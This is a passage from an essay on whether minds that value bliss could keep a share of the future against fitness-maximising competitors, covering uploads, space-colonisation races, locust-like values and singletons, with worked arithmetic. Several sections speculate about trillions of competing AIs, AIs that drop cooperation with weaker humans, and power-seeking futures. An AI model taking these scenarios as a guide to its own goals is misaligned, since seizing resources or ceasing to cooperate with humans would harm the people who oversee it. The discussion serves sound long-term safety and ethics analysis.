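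Bostrom's first scenario begins with uploads, his word for minds like Hanson's ems. Engineers learn to divide these minds into modules for tasks such as arithmetic and language, and to connect modules from different people. An upload that needs arithmetic only for its accounts can then rent a better arithmetic module than its own. Later it hires a language module to express its thoughts, and finally an executive module that reads its goals and makes its decisions. Some uploads go on doing everything themselves, like people who enjoy growing their own vegetables, but they produce less and gradually lose out.

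The economy might come to consist of single modules and vast colonies of modules, and contain nothing like a person. A module that only does arithmetic may have no feelings. A colony may have none either, just as most of us don't think a company has feelings beyond those of the people in it. A society far richer and cleverer than ours could therefore have nobody in it to enjoy the wealth. Bostrom thinks this future would be worthless because the machines wouldn't be conscious. He doesn't object to machines replacing human bodies.

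The scenario assumes that modules from different minds work well together. If each mind's arithmetic, language and executive modules had to be tailored to one another, the most efficient package might still be about as complex as a human mind. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no strong reason to expect it, since software minds could exchange information much faster than brains can. Firms today still do many jobs themselves because hiring and supervising contractors costs money. Uploads might likewise stop outsourcing well before they had lost all their conscious parts.

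In Bostrom's second scenario, workers are conscious but do nothing for its own sake. Our tastes for jokes, games, dancing and friendship helped our ancestors to reproduce, but they may not help the minds of the future. The most successful minds might work without a break on dull tasks that improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Bostrom thinks this world would be badly impoverished even though its workers were conscious. If the workers found the work blissful, a hedonist would have no complaint, but a pluralist would still object to the loss of things like dancing and friendship.

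### Why we have time for fun

We have leisure partly because few of us are trying to have as many descendants as possible. A man with that aim would donate sperm as often as clinics allowed. Most couples in rich countries have fewer children than they could support. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium. Our desires evolved when wanting sex and loving babies were enough to produce large families, but contraception now lets people satisfy those desires and still have small ones.

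If technology and society stayed as they are, evolution would probably raise birth rates again by giving people a stronger desire for descendants or a dislike of contraception. Customs with the same effect can spread faster than genes. The Hutterites, a religious community opposed to birth control, had about nine children per woman in the studies Bostrom cites.

Slow reproduction also protects our standard of living, because average income rises only when the economy grows faster than the population. A human child takes 15 years to mature, but an upload could copy itself almost instantly and the copy could start work at once. Suppose the economy doubles every year while the number of uploads doubles every month. After a year there would be 4,096 times as many uploads and twice as much income, so average income would fall to 1/2,048 of its starting level. In practice, population growth would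 stop sooner, when average income fell to the cost of running a mind. An upload that spent a tenth of its income on fun could then no longer pay for its computing.

### Would anyone still need to show off?

Play might survive because it impresses others. Only a healthy peacock can grow an enormous tail, so the tail is reliable evidence of health, and human poetry, jokes and parties may work similarly. Our distant ancestors also spent time on activities with no obvious practical use, so the recent change in our circumstances can't explain all such behaviour.

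Bostrom doubts that this will preserve play. Animals use many of their displays to attract mates, and a mind that copies itself doesn't need a mate. Future minds may also be able to prove their qualities with less effort. A bank deciding whether to lend asks for financial records and mostly ignores the applicant's watch. Similarly, an auditor who could inspect a mind's code could certify that it was healthy without asking it to write a poem.

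A display can also prove someone's wealth without the performer or the audience enjoying it, and a hedonist would then see no value in it. Kwakiutl chiefs on the north-west coast of America competed for prestige by publicly destroying large amounts of their own wealth. Software minds could do the same by burning fuel.

### Extinction or a shrinking share

Bostrom calls beings that keep consciousness and activities they enjoy for their own sake "eudaemonic agents". Their rivals are fitness-maximisers, which put everything into survival, growth and copying. Eudaemonic agents could lose so many resources to fitness-maximisers that they die out. They could also survive indefinitely, perhaps without their numbers falling, but as a shrinking share of a growing civilisation.

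Suppose a happy civilisation keeps the Milky Way for ever while fitness-maximisers take the other 20 billion or so galaxies we could reach. A classical utilitarian would regard this as a disaster, though people in the Milky Way might never notice, because nearly all the energy that could have produced happiness would have gone to something else. Someone who thinks one galaxy of wonderful lives is about as good as a future can get would see hardly any loss. A negative utilitarian's verdict would depend on whether the fitness-maximisers were suffering.

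Bostrom describes another kind of loss, in which people survive but give up their way of life. Eudaemonic agents who can see that they are falling behind may cut back on enjoyment to keep up. They might permanently suppress or remove their old inclinations. This could happen quickly, since they need only foresee defeat.

### The pure replicator

*The Universal Plot* (Gómez-Emilsson, 2017) describes the most extreme competitor, a pure replicator, which maximises its fitness and doesn't care how it or anyone else feels. Spiegelman's test-tube RNA came close. Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* recounts how Spiegelman repeatedly moved copies of a virus's RNA to fresh supplies of ingredients. After 74 generations, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 chemical units to 220, because strands that had lost the instructions for making a virus copied themselves faster than those that hadn't. Sotala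 fears that technology will change us in the same way, by removing the constraints that made human traits useful.

Spiegelman's RNA could lose so much only because the experimenters supplied everything else it needed to be copied. A virus outside the laboratory has to get into cells and build a protective coat, so it can't discard the instructions for doing so. Minds competing for stars would have no experimenter to help them, so they might need to keep a great deal that the RNA could lose.

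Gómez-Emilsson also states the argument formally. Imagine an intelligence that needs a job done and can choose between several systems, such as brains or computers, to do it. Each system has an efficiency e, which measures how well it turns inputs into the required outputs for the resources it uses. It also has a valence v while it works. The intelligence chooses the system with the highest expected value of

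U(e, v)

averaged over the inputs it expects to meet. Gómez-Emilsson calls the intelligence altruistic if U goes up when v goes up. A pure replicator ignores v.

Suppose system A has an efficiency of 100 and a valence of −20, while system B has an efficiency of 95 and a valence of +20. A pure replicator chooses A. An altruist that adds half the valence to the efficiency scores A at 90 and B at 105, so it chooses B and gets 5 per cent less done. If it always makes choices like this, it will grow more slowly than the pure replicator.

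This conclusion assumes that altruism brings no reproductive advantage large enough to offset its disadvantages. That could be false. If enough customers refused to buy from firms with miserable workers, for example, firms that cared about v would earn more than firms that didn't. Gómez-Emilsson considers such rewards but doubts that they would last, because a neighbouring society without the reward might develop more efficient minds, which could then invade and abolish the reward. He hopes to find environments that inherently reward altruism, so that no society could be stable without it, but he gives no example.

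His argument also doesn't show how much efficiency an agent loses by caring about valence, and the loss may be small if the agent cares only a little. An agent that maximises e + wv, where w is the weight it gives to valence, never gives up more efficiency than w times the valence it gains. If w were 0.1 in the example above, A would score 98 and B 97, so the agent would choose A and lose no efficiency.

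Small improvements in workers' mood could also reduce efficiency very little. Suppose that making a worker x points happier than the most efficient mood reduces efficiency by x²/1,000 per cent. A 10-point improvement would then reduce efficiency by only 0.1 per cent, while a 100-point improvement would reduce it by 10 per cent. People who wanted their workers to be slightly happier would therefore be much harder to outcompete than people who wanted them to be as happy as possible. But if the most efficient mood were agony, a 10-point improvement wouldn't help the workers much.

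### How long would the contest have to last?

A made-up example shows how much depends on the cost. Suppose hedonic agents start with 99 per cent of all resources and spend 5 per cent of their growth on bliss, while their rivals spend nothing on it and double in every period. In the time it takes the rivals to double, hedonic agents multiply their resources by 2^0.95, or about 1.93. After n periods,

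hedonic resources ÷ rivals' resources = 99 × 2^(−0.05n)

The two sides are equal when n is log₂(99)/0.05, or about 133. If hedonic agents devote half their growth to bliss, the rivals catch up after about 13 doublings.

We can compare these numbers with the room available for growth. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, an average of about 19 trillion watts. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much, so a civilisation would need 44 doublings to use all of the Sun's output. Using 200 billion stars like the Sun, roughly the number of stars in the Milky Way, would take another 38. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that radio signals sent from Earth could eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars. Using all of those stars would take 33 more doublings, for a total of 115. Most stars are dimmer than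 the Sun, but even if the average star were a twentieth as bright, the total would fall by only about four.

| Share of growth spent on bliss | Rivals' doublings before they catch up | Hedonic share once the two sides use every reachable star |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 663 | 98% |
| 5% | 133 | 60% |
| 10% | 66 | 2% |
| 50% | 13 | about 1 part in 20 quadrillion |

Hedonic agents who spend 5 per cent still have most of the stars at the end, but those who spend 10 per cent have almost none. Nobody knows what share a real civilisation would have to spend, so we can't tell which row is most realistic. Even in the last row, where nearly everything in the universe would belong to others, hedonic agents would have as much energy as 100,000 suns give off, or about two billion billion times what humanity uses now.

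In the table, both sides grow exponentially until they run out of stars, which is physically impossible. World energy supply rose by 1.7 per cent in 2025. If that continued, 115 doublings would take about 4,700 years, but light needs around 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. The nearest large galaxy outside our own group is about 6 million light-years away, according to *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022). Because space is expanding, even a traveller who left today at the speed of light could never reach a galaxy now more than about 16.6 billion light-years away. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region within that distance the affectable universe.

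A civilisation that spreads in every direction at a constant speed fills a volume proportional to the cube of the time elapsed. Each doubling takes about 26 per cent of the time already elapsed, so after a million years the next doubling takes 260,000 years, and after a billion it takes 260 million.

The light-speed limit on expansion may help hedonic agents, because a group that spends 5 per cent of its wealth on bliss might advance at the frontier almost as quickly as one that spends none. But Bostrom points out that populations can still grow exponentially while their resources grow much more slowly. Each mind would then have fewer resources, and competition for stars that already had owners would become fiercer.

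A small disadvantage may do little harm in a short race for empty territory but be ruinous if groups can take resources from one another, because the contest then doesn't end after 115 doublings. If hedonic agents lost only 0.01 per cent of their resources relative to their rivals each century, their lead of 99 to 1 would be gone after 4.6 million years, and stars can shine for billions of years.

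### Does competition produce kindness?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more hopeful. In a December 2025 keynote, published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, Millidge (2026) asks what would happen if trillions of AI systems competed with none in charge. He accepts that the competition could be extremely harsh, but points out that plankton have competed harshly for a very long time, in water that is much the same everywhere, and no super-plankton has replaced all the others.

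One reason is that energy spent on one ability isn't available for another, so no organism can be the best at everything. Each new species also creates opportunities for others, such as parasites. And as a species becomes common, others evolve to exploit or resist it, so its advantage shrinks. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. Suppose fitness-maximisers grow 5 per cent faster than hedonic agents when they are rare, but this advantage falls steadily to zero as their share of all resources rises to half. Their share would then never rise above half.

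That would protect hedonic agents only if their values themselves gave them an advantage when they were rare. Plankton species occupy different niches, but natural selection has shaped all of them for reproduction. Likewise, a future economy could have a million kinds of specialist, none of which cared about bliss. If hedonic agents did well in some trade, a fitness-maximiser could learn the same trade without spending money on pleasure.

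Millidge also argues, more directly, that competition produced many of our values. Groups that cooperate defeat people who fight alone. Affection holds such groups together, and anger makes people punish cheats. Curiosity and play help animals learn. He finds similar drives in many other mammals, and thinks societies of AIs might develop them too.

Game theory supports the part about cooperation. Suppose two traders each gain 3 if both are honest and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 5 and the other gains nothing. After each deal, they have a 90 per cent chance of meeting again. One trader starts out honest and then copies the other's last move. Against this trader, always being honest earns an average total of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, while always cheating earns 5 + 9 = 14. But if the chance of meeting again is only 10 per cent, honesty earns 3.3 and cheating earns 5.1.

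Millidge says that cooperative values evolve only among agents that have roughly equal power, can gain something from one another, communicate well, and remember how others have behaved. The agents must also be unable to calculate the best move in every situation. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't work out exactly when stealing would pay. AIs might be able to, and then they wouldn't need such rules. AIs with single-minded goals might also have less to trade with one another than people do, since each person wants many things. But AIs that could read one another's minds might find cheating almost impossible. They would cooperate very well, but many of the values that now discourage cheating would no longer have a purpose.

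Equal power is the condition that matters most for anyone who can't fight back. In the trading example, suppose one trader is so weak that it has to keep dealing honestly even when cheated. Cheating it every time is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, compared with 30 for treating it fairly. A reader of *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* observes that humans have learned to cooperate with humans of similar power but have treated other animals very differently. Someone defending the talk concedes in reply that competition doesn't always produce goodness, and that cooperation between AIs need not include humans.

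Millidge notes that the strongest agent can still be weaker than all the others together, so the others may be able to form a coalition against it. However, a coalition mainly has reason to protect members who contribute something. Hedonium would be a very poor ally, since it might have no skills, no memory and no way to punish anyone. It would survive only if somebody powerful cared about it for its own sake.

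The same problem can arise inside a society whose leaders cooperate well. *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes* reports that Morgan MacInnes and Allan Dafoe argued that competition between states sometimes forces them to sacrifice their own citizens' welfare. Liam Patell replied with a model from evolutionary game theory. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Patell found that states can settle into arrangements that preserve citizens' welfare under some conditions, such as when only two states compete. This finding gives limited reassurance if thousands of powers are competing for a galaxy.

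Another speaker, Richard Ngo, expected future beings to differ greatly in power and proposed that their relations resemble those between parents and children. Parents care for children who can't repay them, but that love evolved because children carry their parents' genes. A powerful AI would have no such reason to love a human or a blissful mind.

Readers of the transcript also question whether useful cooperation is the same as friendship. One compares it to his childhood habit of relying on his parents to drive him places, which he dropped almost as soon as it stopped being useful. An AI that was friendly only because friendliness was useful could drop its friends just as easily. Another reader is glad that companies can make agreements and build reputations, but thinks a world containing only companies would be dead. Hedonists have a particular reason to agree, because two agents could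 cooperate perfectly without feeling anything.

Competition produced us, but that doesn't mean we should want more of it. In *Consciousness and Competition*, an interview on the ForeCast podcast, Joe Carlsmith imagines small fish that create middle-sized fish, which are deciding whether to create big fish. The middle-sized fish may be glad that the process produced them. But big fish eat smaller ones, so the middle-sized fish would be wise to stop the process there.

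### What would a world of pure replicators feel like?

If pure replicators did take over, hedonists would care a great deal whether the replicators felt anything. Gómez-Emilsson observes that our genes, which have no values, built brains that feel pleasure and pain. He infers that both feelings must be efficient solutions to at least some problems. But evolution could only modify existing brains, and engineers could try designs that it never reached.

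In his best case, minds that run on gradients of bliss do every job better than any alternative. Pure replicators would then fill the universe with bliss because it was the most efficient way to get things done. He considers this so lucky that it would probably make him believe in a benevolent God or a benevolent simulation. In his worst case, only unpleasant states have this advantage, and every future mind either suffers or feels nothing. He thinks it much more likely that pleasure and pain would each be useful for some jobs. The best designs might also not be conscious at all.

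Which of these is right depends partly on what consciousness does. If an experience is a kind of computation, replicators would keep it only where that computation was the most efficient available. Gómez-Emilsson prefers the view that consciousness is a physical property that brains use to process information efficiently. Pearce has suggested that the property is quantum coherence, a delicate physical state that could let many parts of the brain act as a single unit. If he were right, replicators might benefit from building conscious minds. But Gómez-Emilsson admits that the brain seems much too hot for such states to last, and that the theory looks very unlikely.

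Carlsmith explains the fear of an empty universe by comparing joy and consciousness to holidays. Employers in the most competitive businesses allow only as much holiday as keeps their staff productive, and they would allow none if they could build digital workers that didn't need it. In the same way, competition might remove love, beauty and even consciousness wherever a mind could work without them.

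However, Carlsmith doubts that the winners would be mindless. Locusts strip a field without planning for the next one, a cancer dies with the patient it kills, and neither could build a spaceship. To win a long contest for the universe, a replicator would need excellent technology and a deep understanding of the world, so he expects such a future to contain "godlike minds", whether or not they are conscious. He takes little comfort in how intricate the machinery might be, and would want to know about the minds in charge, including whether they had moral status.

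There is some reason to think such minds would be conscious. They would have to keep track of their own beliefs and plans, and some philosophers think that any mind that does this in enough detail is automatically conscious. If so, competition couldn't remove consciousness without also removing abilities the replicators needed. But being conscious wouldn't make their experiences pleasant, since a mind might be aware of itself and its surroundings without enjoying or minding anything.

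Ng's theory of the resources that feelings use suggests that competition would favour mild feelings over intense pleasure or suffering. If a feeling twice as strong uses four times the resources, as in the example in the previous section, pure replicators would use the weakest feelings that still guided behaviour reliably. They might feel slightly pleased when something went well and slightly annoyed when it didn't. A galaxy of such minds could still contain far more pleasure and pain than Earth ever has, because there would be so many of them.

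Gómez-Emilsson also thinks a competitive world might settle into any of several stable states, with different feelings useful in each. Two designs might be equally efficient, but minds built on different designs might work badly together. Each mind would then do best to use the more common design, just as drivers do best to keep to the side of the road everyone else uses. Whichever design became common first could therefore last for a very long time. If it were the pleasant one, even replicators that did not care about pleasure would have a reason to keep it.

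## Could those who value bliss hold their share of the future?

The hedonic agents in our growth example fell behind because they spent part of their growth on bliss while they were still competing, but they could have waited. A civilisation that wants to fill space with happy minds can expand just as fast as one that cares only about expanding, and start producing happiness once there is nothing left to claim. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi says the earliest version of this argument he knows of is Carl Shulman's, from 2012.

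### Expand first, enjoy later

The race would probably be between self-copying probes, which land at a star, build more probes and launch them at stars further out. Each probe has to carry an engine, fuel, shielding, star maps, a library of technology and an AI able to run the whole process. An extra instruction to produce happiness when the race is over might add a billionth to the data and slow the probe by a trillionth. Over ten billion light-years, the probes of a civilisation that values happiness would then arrive less than four days late, a much smaller effect than that of luck with dust and the spacing of stars.

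In an endless race, even this handicap would eventually let rivals overtake the happy civilisation. But if it starts ten light-years ahead, they would have to travel ten trillion light-years to catch up, which is far beyond the edge of the affectable universe.

The instruction also has to survive copying. Computers can store several copies and follow the majority. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, a majority of three copies will be wrong about three times in a trillion, and a majority of five about once in 100 quadrillion.

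People could launch probes before settling what happiness is, with instructions to obey later messages from home. They could then keep debating hedonism for as long as the race lasted, provided that rivals couldn't forge the messages. They could also start using some stars for bliss before the race ended, because a star far enough behind the frontier no longer affects who gets the remaining ones.

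This is a special case of the strategy-stealing assumption, a term Carlsmith takes from an essay by Paul Christiano. The assumption is that agents with good values can copy any rival's strategy and so have no built-in disadvantage. Suppose they control 99 per cent of all resources and a rival controls 1 per cent. They can split into 99 groups, each as large as the rival, and have every group do whatever the rival does. By symmetry, each group should do as well as the rival on average, so together they keep 99 per cent. The argument works for a majority but not for a small minority, which can't copy a strategy that depends on having many allies.

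It also assumes that both sides save at the same rate. If the rival invests everything in future influence and the others invest only a tenth of what they have, the rival has 1 unit invested against their 9.9 and can expect about 9 per cent of the future instead of 1. The majority could recover some of the lost share by taxing savings.

### Which values can afford to wait?

A classical utilitarian values an hour of bliss equally whether it occurs today or in ten billion years, whoever feels it and however its makers obtained the energy. In a July 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, Carlsmith imagines a utilitarian competing with an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The utilitarian can do everything the AI does until the last step, and then make hedonium instead of paperclips.

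He also distinguishes the labour that gets something done, the values that direct it, and whatever those values are meant to benefit. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, the parents' love directs it and the children benefit. Similarly, a machine that feels nothing could win the race on a hedonist's instructions, for the benefit of blissful minds that don't exist yet.

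Those who value bliss can safely store the instructions for hedonium in a file and make it after the competition ends. Many other values are harder to postpone. Someone who thinks it matters to keep promises can't break them for a billion years and make up for it afterwards. Someone who wants human beings to survive has to protect fragile bodies throughout the competition, and a rival that doesn't need humans could threaten to release a plague.

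Some hedonists can't postpone acting on their values. Bliss in the distant future does nothing for an animal in pain today, so people who want to abolish suffering have to spend resources now. Pearce also wants the minds that do the world's work to be happy, and postponing that means using workers who aren't. Suppose that settling a star eventually produces 1,000 units of happiness but causes 1 unit of suffering in the probe that gets there. A classical utilitarian would launch the probe, but a lexical negative utilitarian would not, because on that view no amount of happiness can outweigh the suffering.

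### A race that everyone would like to end

Competition can leave everybody worse off than they need be, as when two countries each build a huge arsenal only because the other is doing so. It can also favour one side's values over another's, even when no resources are wasted. Carlsmith thinks people often confuse these two problems. If everyone would prefer to stop competing, they have a reason to look for an agreement, and he is optimistic that better technology will help them reach one. But if one side likes how things are going, there may be no agreement that both sides would accept.

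*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) gives the standard model of a wasteful race through space. Colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources there, and launch "seeds" at other oases. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so whoever arrives first gets it. If colonists' values vary and no one is in charge, those who advance fastest eventually hold the frontier, whatever else they care about.

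Suppose each colony at the frontier launches a million seeds and a thousand survive to found new colonies. One group could launch sooner, with fewer seeds, or aim further away, where fewer would survive. It would still grow, and it would pull ahead, so others would have to do the same to stay at the front. Hanson shows that this continues until, on average, only one seed from each colony at the leading edge survives, and almost everything launched there is lost on the way.

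A small example shows why the racers would prefer to stop. Two groups each own half a galaxy and want a second, empty one. They can burn some of what they own to get there faster, and they divide the new galaxy in proportion to how much each has burned. If one group burns a and the other burns b, the first ends up with

(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b)

galaxies. Neither can improve its result when both burn a quarter of a galaxy, which leaves each with 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. If they had agreed to share the new galaxy and burn nothing, each would have had a whole one. Hedonists and paperclip-makers could both sign that agreement gladly.

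Even without an agreement, hedonists who didn't mind arriving late might be able to use what the fastest colonists left behind, as long as nobody came back for it. Hanson predicts that those colonists would hurry on, leaving large quiet regions with vast unused resources behind the frontier.

Hanson's colonists also make many short journeys, so selection acts over many generations. *Relativistic Colonization* discusses a proposal to launch probes from a single solar system directly to every reachable galaxy, though its preferred method is closer to Hanson's. With a few long journeys, the fastest colonists would have far less time to replace everyone else.

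How much fuel would such a race burn? Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, considers a civilisation that makes a fraction f of its mass into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them. If the conversion is perfect, the probes' speed is

v = c√(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light. Using half the mass as fuel gives 87 per cent of the speed of light, using 90 per cent gives 99.5, and using 99 per cent gives 99.995. Going from 90 to 99 per cent leaves a tenth as many probes and gets them to a galaxy a billion light-years away about five million years sooner.

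If the first to arrive takes the whole galaxy, a lead of five million years is decisive, so people may burn extra fuel even for a small gain in speed. Dust might limit how much they burn, because at high enough speeds, hitting a single grain can destroy a probe. Once everyone is flying as fast as is safe, there is little point in burning more.

Sandberg also finds that such a contest needn't end in shares proportional to each side's resources. If each side can see the other's plans, the richer one can send the same probes to the same places slightly faster and take everything. Hedonists with 40 per cent of the resources could therefore end up with nothing.

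### Rivals who like the race

Carlsmith worries most about locust-like values, which prize growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake, because a rival that enjoys burning galaxies has nothing to gain from an agreement to stop. If burning a galaxy makes the next journey 1 per cent faster, a paperclip-maker has to weigh that gain against all the paperclips it could have made instead, while a locust gives up nothing it wants.

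Suppose one of the two groups competing for the empty galaxy is a locust, and it burns all of the half-galaxy it already holds. The hedonists' best reply is to burn about 0.21 of a galaxy. They keep 0.29 at home and win 29 per cent of the new galaxy, for a total of 0.59. The locust gets the other 71 per cent. The hedonists could copy the locust exactly and win half the new galaxy, but they would have nothing left at home, so their total would fall to 0.5 and they would end up with less bliss.

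This disadvantage is greatest near the end of the race. Early on, one extra galaxy can lead to thousands more, so hedonists have nearly as much reason as a locust to burn fuel. When only a few galaxies remain, hedonists would rather save what they have, while a locust would keep burning fuel.

Carlsmith admits that it is a little unfair to search all possible values for the ones that are hardest to beat, since actual competitors may be nothing like them. He also doubts that competitors can be put in a single ranking, because the winner can depend on the environment. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. But an agent doesn't have to start out valuing growth above all else. If it comes to value growth even a little for its own sake, it may gain a small advantage, and selection could then favour agents that value growth more.

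### Scruples, drift and haste

A rival that is willing to lie and steal has options that a more scrupulous agent lacks. In principle, classical utilitarians would lie, steal or break any promise if doing so produced more happiness overall. But that makes them harder to trust, and other groups might leave them out of the agreements that could end a wasteful race.

The most competitive strategy may itself cause suffering, for example by using terrified workers or keeping a population under tyranny. A classical utilitarian would weigh this suffering against the gains. If frightened workers would win 10 per cent more stars, and those stars would later produce bliss for a trillion years, the utilitarian would usually accept the suffering. Negative utilitarians would refuse and fall behind. Carlsmith doesn't think we can rely on freer societies to win, because the evidence that they do covers only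 about a century.

Colonists could also lose interest in bliss over time. A rival that doesn't care what its descendants value doesn't have to use resources to keep them loyal. If one hedonic colony in 10,000 lost its original values in each generation and none ever regained them, about 90 per cent would still be hedonic after 1,000 generations, but only 37 per cent after 10,000.

Bostrom points out that accurate copying doesn't prevent values from changing, because minds can also change by learning, gaining new abilities or meeting new ideas. He suggests that a mind about to alter itself could appoint a trusted copy with the power to reverse the change. The copy would have to judge whether the change had corrupted the original values or improved them, which is hard if those values were mistaken.

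A deeper problem with waiting is that, as Assadi notes, competition can change what people want, and stopping it later doesn't change them back. Agents that spend billions of years rewarding whatever helps them expand may end up wanting only to expand. They might still remember the instruction to make hedonium but see no reason to follow it.

Groups that act quickly could also outcompete those that stop to reflect. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent that never considers whether its strategy causes suffering and so acts sooner than one that does. Over long distances, though, a small gain in speed makes up for a late start. Sandberg calculates that on a journey of a billion light-years, it is worth waiting a year to go faster by a billionth of the speed of light. A civilisation could therefore think for a century and still arrive first if its probes were faster by one part in ten million.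 The greater risk is losing the nearby stars, because a group that takes them quickly can use them to launch faster probes at distant galaxies.

Hedonists would find it harder to copy a rival's recklessness than its speed. Suppose they value their own victory at 3 and the rival's at 2, because the rival's world would contain some happiness. The rival values its own victory at 3 and the hedonists' at 0, and both sides value total destruction at 0. The hedonists can launch a weapon with a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of destroying everything. If they hold back, the rival can use a similar weapon. If neither side attacks, each has an even chance of winning.

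The rival would attack if it got the chance, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Holding back is therefore worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to the hedonists. Attacking is worth 1.8 to them and surrendering at once is worth 2, so they surrender. They lose because they care what happens after a defeat. If the rival's world would contain no happiness, they would attack instead.

### Can anyone defend a star?

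Waiting is pointless if someone else can take the stars afterwards. Sandberg assumes that nobody will, because defenders with advanced technology could destroy their own resources rather than hand them over. An invader would then have spent resources on an expedition and gained nothing. He recognises that this threat may not deter an invader that wants something other than resources. A locust might want to see a galaxy burn. Hedonists who carried out the threat would also destroy their own blissful minds.

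People often tell Carlsmith that they are confident defence beats attack in space, and their confidence surprises him. One reader of his talk thinks there is perhaps an 80 per cent chance that they are right in most respects, and concludes that letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. The 20 per cent figure holds only if locusts do little damage when defence wins. If locusts could even then claim 30 per cent of the galaxies by arriving first, the expected loss would be 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44 per cent.

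The same reader thinks vacuum decay might be about as serious a threat as locusts. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. If it can be triggered, a group with very few resources might be able to do it. Fortifying a star would not protect it, so someone would have to prevent vacuum decay everywhere.

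The expansion of the universe will eventually help defenders. In about 100 billion years, clusters of galaxies will be so far apart that nothing can travel between them. Assadi compares this to the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where hunter-gatherers kept their way of life partly because farmers from the mainland couldn't reach them by ship. But hedonists would have to survive until then, and any rivals in the same cluster could still reach them.

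### Banning rivals, or taxing them

If defence isn't enough, people who value happiness could try to change the competition itself. Bostrom first considers preventing fitness-maximisers from arising. Perfect copying would stop random mutations, but learning and experiment could still produce dangerous changes. Only a completely static society could rule those out, and he thinks such a society would be undesirable in itself. Prevention would also come too late, since some people alive today would gladly give up leisure and make endless copies of themselves. He sees no way to remove them that is both practical and ethical, so bans can only help with particular dangers, such as AIs with goals hostile to human values.

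Bostrom prefers to use taxes and subsidies to change what succeeds. Suppose a company with no conscious workers earns 10 while an equally large company of happy people earns 8. If a government takes 1 from the first and gives it to the second, both end up with 9 and neither outgrows the other. Society still benefits from the efficient company. He points out that happy people could even end up with more if unfeeling robots that own property enlarge the economy, because half of an economy of 200 is worth more than four fifths of an economy of 100.

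People who value happiness could pay for it themselves, but Bostrom worries that powerful fitness-maximisers would steal from them or persuade governments to change the law, and that some happy people's descendants would come to value other things. There is also a free-rider problem. A million people may all want happy minds to exist in the distant future, but each knows that their own contribution will make hardly any difference. They may all spend their money on something else, even though they would all have preferred everyone to contribute.

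Happy agents might also find safety in an alliance. Human allies can change sides, but advanced minds might be able to commit permanently and prove it by letting others inspect their code. If a war broke out, the opposing coalitions would compete for uncommitted agents, and some happy agents could negotiate a guaranteed place on the side that went on to win. Bostrom thinks this would be a wasteful and risky way to reach an arrangement that everyone could have set up without a war.

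### Why a local power may not be enough

If one country taxes its most efficient companies to support happy ones, happy people can flourish there, but its economy will grow more slowly than those of countries without the tax. The tax stops selection between companies but not between countries, so Bostrom concludes that the country will lose its influence or abandon the policy. A singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, has no outside competitors, so it can be less productive without losing influence.

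This argument assumes that the country spends resources on happiness while it is still competing. If it postpones that spending, as Shulman proposed, it can grow as fast as its neighbours and may not need a singleton. So Bostrom's conclusion is strongest if attackers have the advantage over defenders, because a country could then never safely stop competing and start using its resources for happiness.

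A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that nearly everyone shared and enforced. To keep control over cosmic distances, it could give all its colonists a deep desire to obey a few basic laws and to pass that desire on. Bostrom suggests that a singleton's safety standards should rise as technology improves. If the chance of a rebellion is one in 1,000 in the first generation and halves with each new generation, the total chance cannot exceed two in 1,000, however long the singleton lasts.

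Any coordination to protect their share would need to be in place before anyone left to colonize space. Hanson (2008) argues that whether our descendants plunder their surroundings or treat them gently depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Once locust probes, which strip resources in order to spread, are flying away at nearly the speed of light, a new law can do very little to stop them.

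### Other ways for competition to end

Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He thinks the rise of farming was probably such a change. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. He argues that a world government, strong cooperation between independent powers, or a strong advantage for defenders could each in principle prevent such a future.

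Cooperation can work without a government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for a starting place and moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best spots. They monitored and enforced the rules themselves. Countries also restricted the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer.

Agreements are harder when one side might use its gains to demand more. Suppose two powers agree that the stronger would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed territory 60–40 and avoid the fighting, but the weaker power has to worry about what the stronger will do with the extra land. They might jointly build robots to enforce the treaty, if each could be sure the other hadn't tampered with them. Assadi describes a 2015 contest that shows how hard this could be.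 Programmers had to write innocent-looking software for verifying nuclear disarmament that would secretly accept fake warheads as real. The winning program accepted fakes with only a tiny amount of nuclear material.

If nothing else can prevent an evolutionary future, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation) × P(no strong defence)

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier solutions have failed. Someone who puts them at 60, 50 and 40 per cent should think an evolutionary future at least 12 per cent likely. To get below 1 per cent, they would need to put all three at about 20 per cent. The true figure could be higher, since a world government might not use its power well or might not last. Assadi notes that one that collapsed after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time available.

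An evolutionary future wouldn't necessarily be bad, because the definition concerns only whether anyone chose it. Carlsmith suggests that a world of locusts might resemble nature today, about which people have very mixed feelings.

### What control could cost

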